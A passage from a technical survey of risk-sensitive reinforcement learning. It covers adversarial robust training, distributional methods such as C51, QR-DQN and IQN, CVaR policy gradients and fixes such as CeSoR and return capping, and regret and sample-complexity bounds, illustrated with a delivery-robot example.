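For large problems, researchers often train a second agent to act as the adversary. Pinto and colleagues did this in 2017 with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the adversary learns to disturb the main agent so as to minimise the main agent's expected return. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such an adversary doesn't seek out catastrophes, so the main agent never learns to guard against them.

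Their version gives the two agents opposite attitudes to risk. Each agent's neural network has ten output branches, which learn from different samples of that agent's experience and each estimate an action's value. The main agent subtracts 0.1 times the variance of these estimates from the value, while the adversary adds it. This variance measures disagreement between estimates, which isn't the same as the variance of the return.

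Pan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated racetrack. The main agent received small rewards for driving along the road and a reward of −2.5 when the car was damaged or stuck. The adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten steps by the main agent. It joined only after 550,000 training steps, because a main agent that faced it from the start never earned any reward.

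The table shows the average penalty per episode from damage and getting stuck, using the best results that Pan and colleagues report for each method:

| Training method | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten branches | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten branches, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten branches, random disturbance, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
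| Ten branches, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten branches, adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In tests against a trained adversary, the risk term made little difference to agents that had trained with random disturbances. For agents that had trained with an adversary, it improved the score from −1.0 to −0.1, which amounts to one penalty in every 25 episodes. Random disturbances are a weak substitute for an adversary because forcing a crash takes many deliberate steps in one direction.

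These results come from one simulated track, and the final test used the same kind of attack as training. The adversary could only operate the car's own controls, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with a burst tyre or another vehicle. A learned adversary may also miss the worst attack available to it, so the agent's score against it isn't guaranteed to be its worst possible score.

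Rigter applies the idea to agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't explore. His method, RAMBO, uses the model of the environment as the adversary. It trains the model to make pessimistic predictions for actions that the data don't cover, which discourages the agent from exploiting the model's errors.

### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

The main complaint about robust methods is that they can reduce performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely worst case. Rigter makes this complaint but also gives a reason to accept some loss of performance. Passengers and regulators may be reassured less by hearing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes than by knowing that its designers made it slower or less versatile to avoid catastrophe in unlikely situations.

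Another reply is that the designer can choose the size of the set on statistical grounds. Grand-Clément includes such a guarantee. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case value with at least 95% probability. The worst case then covers only models that are plausible given the data. This doesn't help much with rare crashes, because the plausible range stays wide until the robot has made many trips.

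The designer can also limit how often the adversary may depart from the estimated model. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed uncertainty sets that allow departures in at most K states along an episode. The agent adds the number of departures so far to its state. This removes much of the pessimism of rectangular sets and still allows dynamic programming. However, Grand-Clément warns that the agent has to observe which transition probabilities the adversary chose, and the next state alone doesn't reveal them.

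A third option is to change the objective to minimax regret, which Rigter also studies. Regret is the gap between a policy's average return and the best possible average under the same model, and the agent minimises the largest gap across the set of models. With a crash rate between 0 and 4%, the long route's largest regret is 5, if crashes never happen, and the short route's is 3.4, at a crash rate of 4%. The minimax-regret agent therefore takes the short route, while the worst-case agent takes the long one. Minimising regret is less cautious here because a missed gain counts as much as a loss, which is hard to justify if the loss is an injury.

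## How does an agent learn the whole distribution of its returns?

CVaR, EVaR and the other risk measures all summarise a distribution of returns. An agent that learns the whole distribution can calculate any of them from it, so it doesn't have to choose one in advance. Distributional reinforcement learning learns the distribution with a version of the Bellman equation that describes the full range of random returns and their probabilities, rather than only their mean.

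### The distributional Bellman equation

Write Z(x, a) for the random return of an agent that takes action a in state x and then follows its policy. This return is the immediate reward R plus γ times the return from wherever the agent lands:

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma\, Z(X', A')$$

Here X′ and A′ are the next state and action, and D means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation. The idea dates from the 1970s, but Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that it should be central to the field, not just a tool for special purposes such as risk.

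Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips on the short route, with γ = 0.9. The second trip returns 10 or −200, which discounting shrinks to 9 or −180. Adding the first trip's reward gives four possible totals: 19 with probability 96.04%, −170 and −191 with 1.96% each, and −380 with 0.04%. Every Bellman update likewise shrinks the return distributions of the next states, shifts them by the reward and mixes them according to the transition probabilities.

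If the policy is fixed, repeated updates converge to the true distributions from any reasonable starting guess. Bellemare and colleagues proved this with the Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the average gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same level. Each update multiplies the largest distance between the estimated and true distributions, over all states and actions, by at most the discount factor γ, because adding the same reward to both distributions leaves the gaps unchanged and discounting shrinks them.

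Some other ways of measuring distance don't give this result. Total variation, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 10 are at the maximum distance of 1. Discounting by 0.9 changes the returns to 0 and 9, but the total variation is still 1.

### When the policy is improving too

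The guarantee fails once the agent also changes its policy, because a small error can change which action looks best. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one state leads to another in which the agent has two actions. The first always returns 0. The second returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so it is better by 0.01 on average. If the agent's estimate for the second action is too low by 0.02, it prefers the first action and predicts a certain return of 0 from the earlier state. The distance between that prediction and the true distribution is 1, fifty times the original error.

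If the two actions have exactly equal means, the estimated distribution for the earlier state can fail to converge. Under some tie-breaking rules, it alternates forever between a certain return of 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. A risk-neutral agent loses nothing, since the mean is 0 either way and the estimated means still converge. But the CVaR at 5% alternates between 0 and −1.

### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

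An exact return distribution can have any number of possible values, so a practical algorithm has to approximate it. C51, from the same 2017 paper, places probability on 51 fixed values, or atoms. For the Atari games on which Bellemare and colleagues tested it, the atoms ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. A neural network gives 51 probabilities for each action. After a step from x to x′ with reward r, the agent updates the network as follows:

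1. It finds the action in x′ with the highest mean.
2. It moves each of that action's atoms from z to r + γz. Anything beyond the ends of the range goes to the nearest end.
3. It splits the probability of each moved atom between the two nearest grid points. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the atom at 1.2 moves to 2.08, so 80% of its probability goes to 2.0 and 20% to 2.4. This step is the projection.
4. It uses the resulting probabilities p̂ as a target and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ p̂_i log p_i, which is lowest when the network's probabilities match the target.

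The split preserves the average but adds a little spread each time, so C51 tends to overestimate variance. The fixed range can distort estimates of tail risk even more. With atoms from −10 to 10, the robot would record a crash as −10, and the short route's CVaR at 5% would be 2 instead of −74. So the designer has to know before training starts roughly how bad the worst return can be.

The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance, but C51 doesn't minimise it, because minimising it from single samples gives the wrong distribution. The distribution with the smallest average distance to individual sampled returns puts all its probability on the median. For the short route, the agent would learn a certain return of 10 and no chance of a crash.

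### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. For each action, their algorithm, QR-DQN, learns N returns, θ₁ to θ_N, each with probability 1/N. The return θ_i estimates the quantile at level τ_i = (2i − 1)/2N, the midpoint of the probability interval from (i − 1)/N to i/N. The estimates can take any value, so the algorithm doesn't need a fixed range of returns.

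The agent learns these quantiles by quantile regression. In its simplest form, with step size h, the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + h\,\big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{y < \theta_i\}\big)$$

where y is the observed return, or in a longer task the reward plus γ times a quantile from the next state. The indicator **1** equals 1 if y is below the estimate and 0 otherwise.

For a single trip on the short route, y is 10 or −200. Suppose the robot learns 50 quantiles, all starting at 0, with a step size of 1. One update changes three of them like this:

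| Level | After an ordinary trip | After a crash | Average change | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −200 |
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.95 | +0.03 | 10 |
| 51% | +0.51 | −0.49 | +0.49 | 10 |

The average change is the level minus the probability of a return below the estimate. At the 1% level, this is negative until the estimate reaches −200. The size of each step depends only on whether the return fell above or below the estimate, not on how bad a crash was. At this step size, the 51% estimate reaches 10 after about 20 trips, while the 1% estimate reaches −200 after about 20,000 trips, about 400 of them crashes.

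Once the estimates have settled, one of the 50 is at −200 and the rest are at 10. Their mean is 5.8 and their CVaR at 5% is −74, both correct. With only ten quantiles, the lowest level would be 5% and all ten estimates would settle at 10, so both the mean and the CVaR would be wrong. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that quantile methods don't in general learn the mean exactly, whereas C51 does if all the returns stay within its range.

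QR-DQN usually replaces the plain quantile loss with the quantile Huber loss. For an error u = y − θ_i, this is

$$\big|\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big| \times \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & |u| \le \kappa \\ \kappa\big(|u| - \tfrac12\kappa\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Errors larger than κ have the same effect as before, apart from scale. Below κ, the steps shrink as the error approaches zero, which makes a neural network easier to train, but the estimates are no longer exact quantiles. With κ = 1, the robot's 1% estimate settles at about −199.5. The distortion would matter more if the returns were no larger than κ.

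In the full algorithm, the agent picks the next action by its mean return and compares every quantile of the current state with every target from the next one. Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, a Bellman update followed by this quantile approximation still shrinks the error by a factor of γ, where the error is the largest gap between quantiles rather than the average gap. Repeated updates converge to an approximation of the true distribution, because each update keeps only N quantiles.

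### IQN: the quantile level as an input

A year later, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN). The network takes a level τ between 0 and 1 as an input alongside the state, instead of using a fixed list of levels, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return for each action. It converts τ into cosine features and multiplies them by the features of the state so that the two interact.

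To train the network, the agent draws several random levels for the current state and several more for the next one, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. To choose an action, it draws 32 levels and averages the returns at those levels. The size of the network and the amount of training, rather than a fixed N, now limit the resolution.

An agent using IQN can easily calculate CVaR by drawing its levels from 0 to α instead of 0 to 1 and averaging the returns at those levels. For the short route at α = 5%, two fifths of the draws fall below 2% and give −200, and the rest give 10, so the average is −74. Other ways of drawing the levels give other risk measures, including many of the spectral ones.

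### Higher scores for risk-neutral agents

These methods became popular for a reason that had little to do with risk. On a set of 57 Atari games they scored much higher than DQN, the deep Q-network on which all three build, even though the agents still chose actions by their mean. The published scores, as percentages of a human baseline, were:

| Agent | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|
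| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 (2017) | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN (2017) | 915% | 211% |
| IQN (2018) | 1,019% | 218% |

The medians are more informative than the means, because a single game can distort a mean. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, then corrected it to 701% because episodes of one game, Atlantis, ran past the usual 30-minute limit. The IQN paper gives lower figures for QR-DQN, a mean of 864% and a median of 193%, averaged over three training runs.

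Learning a distribution can help even an agent that uses only its mean. The gain probably comes from the way neural networks learn, because C51 learns the same means as ordinary methods in a task small enough for a table of values. Bellemare and colleagues suggested several explanations. Predicting a whole distribution may teach the network more useful features, cross-entropy may be an easier loss to minimise, and gradual changes to a distribution may dampen the instability caused by a changing policy.

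The IQN experiments tested whether distributional agents do better because making many predictions at once helps the network learn useful features. If so, an agent that used one quantile level per update should do about as well as DQN. Instead, its long-term score on six games was about three times DQN's, which surprised Dabney and colleagues. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the level changes between updates and the network still learns many quantiles over time. QR-DQN also used a different optimiser from DQN, so some of its improvement may have come from the optimiser.

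### Which statistics can an agent learn exactly?

An agent can learn the mean return without storing any other statistic, because the mean at one state depends only on the reward and the means at the next states. Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at one state can be computed from the reward and its values at the next states. The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, and so are the first K moments of the return G, which are the averages of G, G² and so on up to G^K.

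Rowland and colleagues proved that among finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(G)], only those equivalent to a set of moments are Bellman closed. Exponential utility is consistent with this result because, with discounting, its value at β depends on the next state's value at βγ, which is a different statistic. Rowland and colleagues also proved that the statistics behind C51 and QR-DQN are not Bellman closed.

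CVaR isn't either. Suppose the agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability, A always returns 20, and B's 50% CVaR is 10. If B always returns 10, the 50% CVaR from the start is 10. If B returns 0 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, its 50% CVaR is still 10, but the 50% CVaR from the start is 15. The agent therefore can't calculate the CVaR from the start using only the CVaRs of A and B.

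The agent also cannot learn a few moments exactly and derive CVaR from them. The short route and the lucky route have the same mean and variance, but their CVaRs at 5% are −74 and 1.6. The agent therefore has to approximate the whole distribution at every update and accept some error.

Rowland and colleagues showed that this error shrinks as the number of quantiles or atoms grows, but their guarantees are weak at the sizes people use. With 200 quantiles, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, they guarantee only that the average error of the quantiles is at most 302, which is uninformative because all returns lie between −100 and 100. In practice, the learned distributions are often much more accurate than this bound implies. The guarantee also covers only the average over all 200 quantiles, while CVaR at 5% depends on the lowest ten, whose average error can be 20 times the overall average.

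### Choosing the action with the best CVaR

Once an agent has a distribution for each action, an obvious way to make it risk-averse is to pick the action with the highest CVaR at every step. The IQN paper tried this on six Atari games. At a 10% risk level, the average score rose in Asterix and Assault and fell in Q*bert and Space Invaders. Dabney and colleagues suggested that caution may simply keep the player alive longer, which often earns more points. Average scores don't measure whether the worst games improved.

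In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved that the recipe optimises neither static nor nested CVaR in general. Their proof uses two small tasks, which can be retold with a parcel-delivery robot. Each delivery attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding and earning 100. The risk level is 10%.

In the first task, if the first attempt fails, the robot can try once more or return the parcel to the depot for a certain reward of 1. A second attempt has a 20% chance of earning nothing, so its CVaR is 0 and the robot returns the parcel. Measured from the start, this policy earns 1 on 20% of deliveries and 100 on the rest, so its static CVaR is 1. A robot that tried again would earn nothing on 4% of deliveries, and its static CVaR would be (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 100)/0.1 = 60.

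In the second task, the robot decides before the first attempt. It can accept a sure 1 or set out to deliver the parcel, with an automatic second attempt if the first fails. The learned distribution for setting out has a CVaR of 60, so the robot sets out. Nested CVaR gives the state after a failure a value of 0, and therefore setting out as well, so an agent that maximised nested CVaR would take the sure 1.

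| Decision | Greedy CVaR rule | Best static CVaR | Best nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a failed attempt | Return the parcel | Try again | Return the parcel |
| Before the first attempt | Set out | Set out | Take the sure 1 |

The rule can produce the wrong policy even when the distributions are perfectly accurate, because it mixes the two approaches. It evaluates each action as if the episode began at the current state, as nested CVaR does. But it then passes the full distribution back to earlier states, whereas nested CVaR would pass back only a risk-adjusted value.

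### The remedy and later work

Lim and Malik keep one distribution for each state and action but change how the agent uses it. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets a threshold s equal to that action's VaR. After each reward r, it replaces s with (s − r)/γ, as in the state augmentation of Bäuerle and Ott, and chooses the action whose return Z falls short of s by the least on average, as measured by E[(s − Z)⁺]. In the first parcel task, the right threshold is 100. After a failed attempt, trying again falls short by 20 on average and returning the parcel falls short by 99, so the robot tries again.

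Lim and Malik's guarantee that their update leaves the optimal distribution unchanged holds only under extra conditions. One is that the best policy depends on the current state alone, because a single distribution per state and action can't represent behaviour that varies with past rewards. They left open whether the method converges to that optimum, and the parcel task shows how it might not. If the robot's early estimates are based on returning the parcel, its VaR at the start is 1. With that value as the threshold, returning the parcel never falls short, while trying again falls short by 0.2 on average. The robot therefore keeps returning the parcel, and its estimated VaR stays at 1.

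The method still did better than the greedy rule in their tests. In one test, the agent chose three times in a row between a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The best fixed policy takes the riskier reward every time at risk levels above about 63%, but the greedy rule takes the safer reward at the last step at risk levels up to about 83%, because it doesn't account for the spread that earlier rewards add to the total.

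Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using prices simulated from 2005–2015 data for ten large American companies. On both simulated prices and real ones from 2016–2019, agents using their method achieved a higher CVaR than agents using the greedy rule, especially at low risk levels. The real-price test had only ten episodes for each policy and stock, so the worst 10% was a single episode. In Asterix, after 30 million steps of training for CVaR at 25%, the greedy agent had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than a risk-neutral agent.

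Later methods, such as that of Ávila Pires and colleagues, let policies depend on the past by including stock, a record of past reward, in the state. Moghimi and Ku, who also track past reward, report better results than earlier distributional agents. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) applies spectral risk measures to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another evaluates them. It covers both agents that explore and agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

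Another approach uses the learned distribution to update the policy as a whole, rather than to choose actions one state at a time. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) adjusts the policy's parameters directly to improve the static CVaR of the whole episode. An agent can also estimate CVaR from a batch of complete episodes without learning a distribution, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes as a common and practical choice.

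## How is a policy trained on its worst outcomes, and how much data does it take?

To improve its CVaR, an agent sorts a batch of complete episodes by return and adjusts its policy to do better on the worst ones. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived the correct adjustment in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, and many later methods build on it.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters, f the probability density of the return and v its α-quantile, the VaR. For a continuous return,

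$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{-\infty}^{v} g\, f(g)\, dg$$

A change in θ alters the probability of each return below v, and it also moves v itself. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \Big[ \int_{-\infty}^{v} g\, \nabla f(g)\, dg + v f(v) \nabla v \Big]$$

The movement of v is hard to estimate, but it drops out. The probability of a return below v is α for every θ, so its gradient is zero, which means that f(v)∇v equals minus the integral of ∇f up to v. Substituting this gives

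$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{-\infty}^{v} (g - v)\, \nabla f(g)\, dg = E\big[(G - v)\, \omega \;\big|\; G \le v\big]$$

Here ω is the same sum of log-probability gradients as in the variance gradient. Computing ω doesn't require knowing the transition law, because that law doesn't depend on θ.

To estimate the gradient from N episodes, the agent sorts the returns and takes the αN-th lowest as its estimate of v. For each of the αN worst episodes, it multiplies ω by (G − v). It then adds up the products and divides by αN.

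Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route with probability p, currently 50%. In a typical batch of 1,000 trips, 500 use the short route and 10 of those end in a crash. At the 5% level, the worst 50 trips are the 10 crashes and 40 trips on the long route, so v is 5. Each crash returns 205 less than v, and each long trip returns exactly v. For a short trip, ω with respect to p is 1/p = 2, so the gradient estimate is 10 × (−205) × 2 / 50 = −82. This matches the true gradient, because the CVaR near this p is 5 − 82p. Since the gradient is negative, the robot lowers p.

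An agent that maximises the mean can subtract any constant from the returns without biasing the gradient, but one that maximises CVaR has to subtract the VaR. Suppose the designer lowers every return by 1,000, which doesn't change the robot's best choice. If the robot skipped the subtraction and applied the ordinary policy gradient to its worst 50 trips, it would estimate the gradient as +1,112 and take the short route more often. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from skipping the subtraction can be arbitrarily large.

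Their own estimate is slightly biased because a sample quantile is a biased estimate of the true quantile. The bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They proved that the method converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow. They tested it on the video game Tetris with 1,000 games per update and a risk level of 5%. Clearing one line earned 1 point and clearing four at once earned 16, which rewards players who build deep gaps and wait for the right piece. The CVaR agent learned to avoid deep gaps, and it had a lower average score but a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral agent.

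The method's weakness is that it needs a lot of data. At a 5% level it discards 95% of the episodes, and at 1% it discards 99%. The robot used fewer than 5% of its trips, because 40 of the worst 50 had a weight of zero. One remedy is importance sampling, in which the agent draws bad episodes more often than they naturally occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. In Tetris at a 1% level, this made training converge more than twice as fast.

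### Blindness to success

Discarding the best episodes can also stop the agent from learning at all. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success" and illustrates it with the Guarded Maze task.

The agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random toll. The toll is exponentially distributed with a mean of 32, so the agent loses an average of 6.4 per crossing. It would lose more than that to the extra steps on the longer path, so the short path has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the toll averages about 76, and the long path has a much higher CVaR.

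At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. With the CVaR policy gradient, the agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and the long path's share rose to as much as 50%. But none of those successful episodes fell in the worst 5%, so none of them affected the policy. The worst episodes were now those in which the agent wandered about and received the full penalty of 32. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of nearly every batch consisted entirely of returns of −32. The quantile v was also −32, so every weight (G − v) was zero and the gradient vanished.

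Tamar and colleagues assumed that returns are continuous. They considered discrete returns a minor issue in practice, because adding a little random noise would make them continuous. In the maze, noise would keep the weights from being exactly zero, but it wouldn't bring any successful episodes into the worst 5%.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that this trap is hard to escape. A policy has a tail barrier of width w if the worst fraction w of its returns are all equal. If w is greater than α, the probability that the agent gets past the barrier within n updates of N episodes each is at most

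$$n\, e^{-2N(w-\alpha)^2}$$

Suppose α is 5%, w is 25% and each batch has 400 episodes. About 100 of them should lie in the flat part of the tail, but the gradient can be nonzero only if 20 or fewer do. Such a batch is so unlikely that the probability of escape is below one in ten million, even over a million updates. When the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same, so the odds are the same for the next batch. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they bring the sample closer to its expected proportions. With these figures, the bound is informative only for barriers wider than about 18%, but the barrier in the maze reached 90%.

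### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, combines two changes. The first, soft risk, starts training at a risk level of 100% and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training, so the agent initially learns from successful episodes as well as bad ones. Soft risk alone makes the agent too tolerant of risk, and in the maze it learned the short path.

The other change is a sampler that makes the training conditions harsher by adjusting the settings of the simulation, such as the probability of a guard and the average toll. After each batch, it moves these settings towards the ones that produced the lowest returns. Importance weights correct for the altered settings, and the agent still runs some episodes under the original ones in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy changes. If the sampler could draw episodes exactly from the worst 5%, and the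 quantile were known, the variance of the gradient would fall by a factor of at least 20, which would make up for the discarded data.

With both changes, the agent can see that the long path succeeds and that the short path is dangerous. The table gives the test results for the maze:

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
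| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN trained to choose by CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

When the distributional agent QR-DQN chose its actions by CVaR, it failed in the same way as the policy gradient, so learning the whole distribution of returns didn't prevent this failure.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At a risk level of 1%, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. It kept a larger distance and avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare accidents. The ordinary CVaR policy gradient had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, although CVaR was its objective.

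In the last test, agents allocated servers to user requests, with a sudden peak in demand about once every 72 one-hour episodes. The CVaR policy gradient ran eight servers all the time, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more when a peak came. CeSoR's CVaR cost at the 1% level was 17% lower than the CVaR policy gradient's and 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. Its average cost was only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's.

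These are the strongest results for very low risk levels among the methods discussed here, but CeSoR needs a designer who can control the training conditions and knows which ones to vary. The designer can easily make a simulated guard appear more often, but not a danger that the simulation leaves out.

### Using all the episodes

Later methods try to learn from every episode without controlling the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, combine two policies:

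$$\pi(a \mid x) = w(x)\, \pi'(a \mid x) + (1 - w(x))\, \pi^{n}(a \mid x)$$

The policy πⁿ is risk-neutral and can learn from all episodes collected so far. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy π′ and the weight w(x), which is the probability of following π′ in state x. The design assumes that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few places. In a version of the maze, the agent mainly has to turn the other way at the start, and from there it can follow πⁿ to the target. Following πⁿ also gets the agent to the target early in training, which removes the flat tail.

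The mixture can hurt performance when the cautious action is the opposite of the one that maximizes average reward. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a simulated moon landing in which landing on the right side of the pad gave a large but unreliable bonus, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

Mead and colleagues' own method keeps every episode but reduces any return G above a cap C to C. The agent then maximises E[min(G, C)]. Since min(G, C) equals C minus the shortfall below C, this is the same as minimising the average shortfall below C, which appears in Rockafellar and Uryasev's CVaR formula. If C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the expected capped return also gives the best CVaR.

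For the robot at p = 50%, a cap of 5 gives a gradient of −4.1, which is 5% of the earlier −82. Capping returns at the current policy's VaR doesn't change the direction of the update, but a higher cap helps. In the Guarded Maze, a failed episode returns −32, and a cap of −10 makes a successful one count as −10. The agent can then distinguish the two, even though its current VaR is −32.

The right cap is unknown at the start, so Mead and colleagues estimate it with a moving average of the current policy's VaR. They also set a minimum, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In a harder version of the Guarded Maze without the limit on step costs, they ran each method six times:

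| Method | Best CVaR path | Short path | Never learned to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

CVaR-PPO applies PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each policy change, to the worst episodes only. In a road navigation task, it did about as well as return capping in six of eight runs but never learned to reach the goal in the other two. The main plot leaves out those two runs, but an appendix includes them.

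Return capping is sensitive to the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked worst. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap attracts the agent to the short path before it has found the long one, while a low cap makes it indifferent to path length and so leaves it free to explore. In the moon-landing task, a minimum cap based on doing nothing gave inconsistent results, so they used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy instead. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

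*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds the gradient of the average VaR at levels up to α to the usual CVaR gradient. That average equals CVaR, so both terms have the same objective. But VaR allows a form of dynamic programming, so every step of every episode can help train the VaR term. In a maze at a 10% level, with only 20 episodes per update, the CVaR policy gradient failed. Return capping reached high returns but didn't find the cautious path on every run, whereas the new method settled on it quickly. The new method also had the highest CVaR in moon-landing and pole-balancing tasks, both at a 20% level.

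It is not known whether the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but the designer can reduce its weight to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantee of a local optimum. In all three tests, the danger came from normally distributed noise, so the results show faster learning at moderate risk levels but provide little evidence about disasters that happen once in a thousand episodes.

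### Optimistic exploration

All these methods make better use of the data that the agent happens to collect. An agent can also choose its actions to learn faster, usually by following the principle of optimism. It gives each action the best value that is still plausible, tries the action with the best such value, and becomes less optimistic as evidence accumulates.

Keramati, Dann and colleagues (2020) applied this principle to CVaR in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. For each action, their method moves some probability from the worst outcomes of the learned return distribution to the highest possible return. It moves less as the agent gains experience with that action. The agent then picks the action whose adjusted distribution has the best CVaR.

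Suppose the robot knows that the long route returns 5 and moves 1/√n of the probability after n trips on the short route. After 100 trips, the shift is 10%, which removes all the crashes and gives the short route an optimistic CVaR of 10. If 2% of trips end in a crash, the optimistic CVaR stays above 5 until the robot has made about 2,800 trips and crashed about 57 times. Optimism can shorten the search for a cautious policy, but an agent trained outside a simulator still learns from real bad outcomes.

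### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists measure the cost of learning in two ways. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one during learning. For a risk measure ρ and K episodes,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ \rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_k) \big]$$

where π* is the best policy and π_k is the one the agent uses in episode k. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or observations that the agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a given distance ε of the best. Most regret bounds grow as √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks as 1/√K. If the regret is c√K, reaching an average shortfall of ε takes c²/ε² episodes. Doubling c therefore quadruples the data.

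*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bounds for static CVaR, and *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) sharpened them. The second paper proved that with S states, A actions, K episodes and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK/α). The bound depends on α because only αK of the K episodes carry information about the tail, and an average over αK episodes has an error of about 1/√(αK). The paper's algorithm matches this limit if the returns satisfy a continuity condition. Otherwise, its regret grows as √(SAK)/α.

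If we ignore constants and logarithms, a risk-neutral agent needs about 40,000 episodes to reach a target of ε = 0.1 in a task with 100 states and 4 actions. An agent trained at the 5% level needs 800,000 under the continuity condition and 16 million for the general guarantee. The bound doesn't grow exponentially with episode length, because static CVaR is computed over the worst 5% of whole episodes, however many steps they have.

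The entropic risk measure can require more data. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, any algorithm whose regret grows as √K over K episodes must have regret that grows exponentially with β and H. Since a loss of size H can dominate the entropic value at a probability as low as about e^(−βH), the agent may need about e^(βH) episodes to see it once. With β = 0.5, that is about 22,000 episodes for 20 steps and 485 million for 40. The regret bounds for the paper's own algorithms were much worse, exponential in βH², and a 2021 paper by Fei and colleagues reduced this gap.

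The exponential factor depends on β times the range of the returns, so it isn't always large enough to be a problem. For one trip by the delivery robot, the range is 210, so β = 0.01 gives a factor of e^2.1, or about 8.

Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied Porteus's recursive version of entropic risk, with β fixed. Their agent can sample any state and action from a simulator, so it doesn't have to explore. They proved that the number of samples must still grow exponentially with β/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that still matter after discounting.

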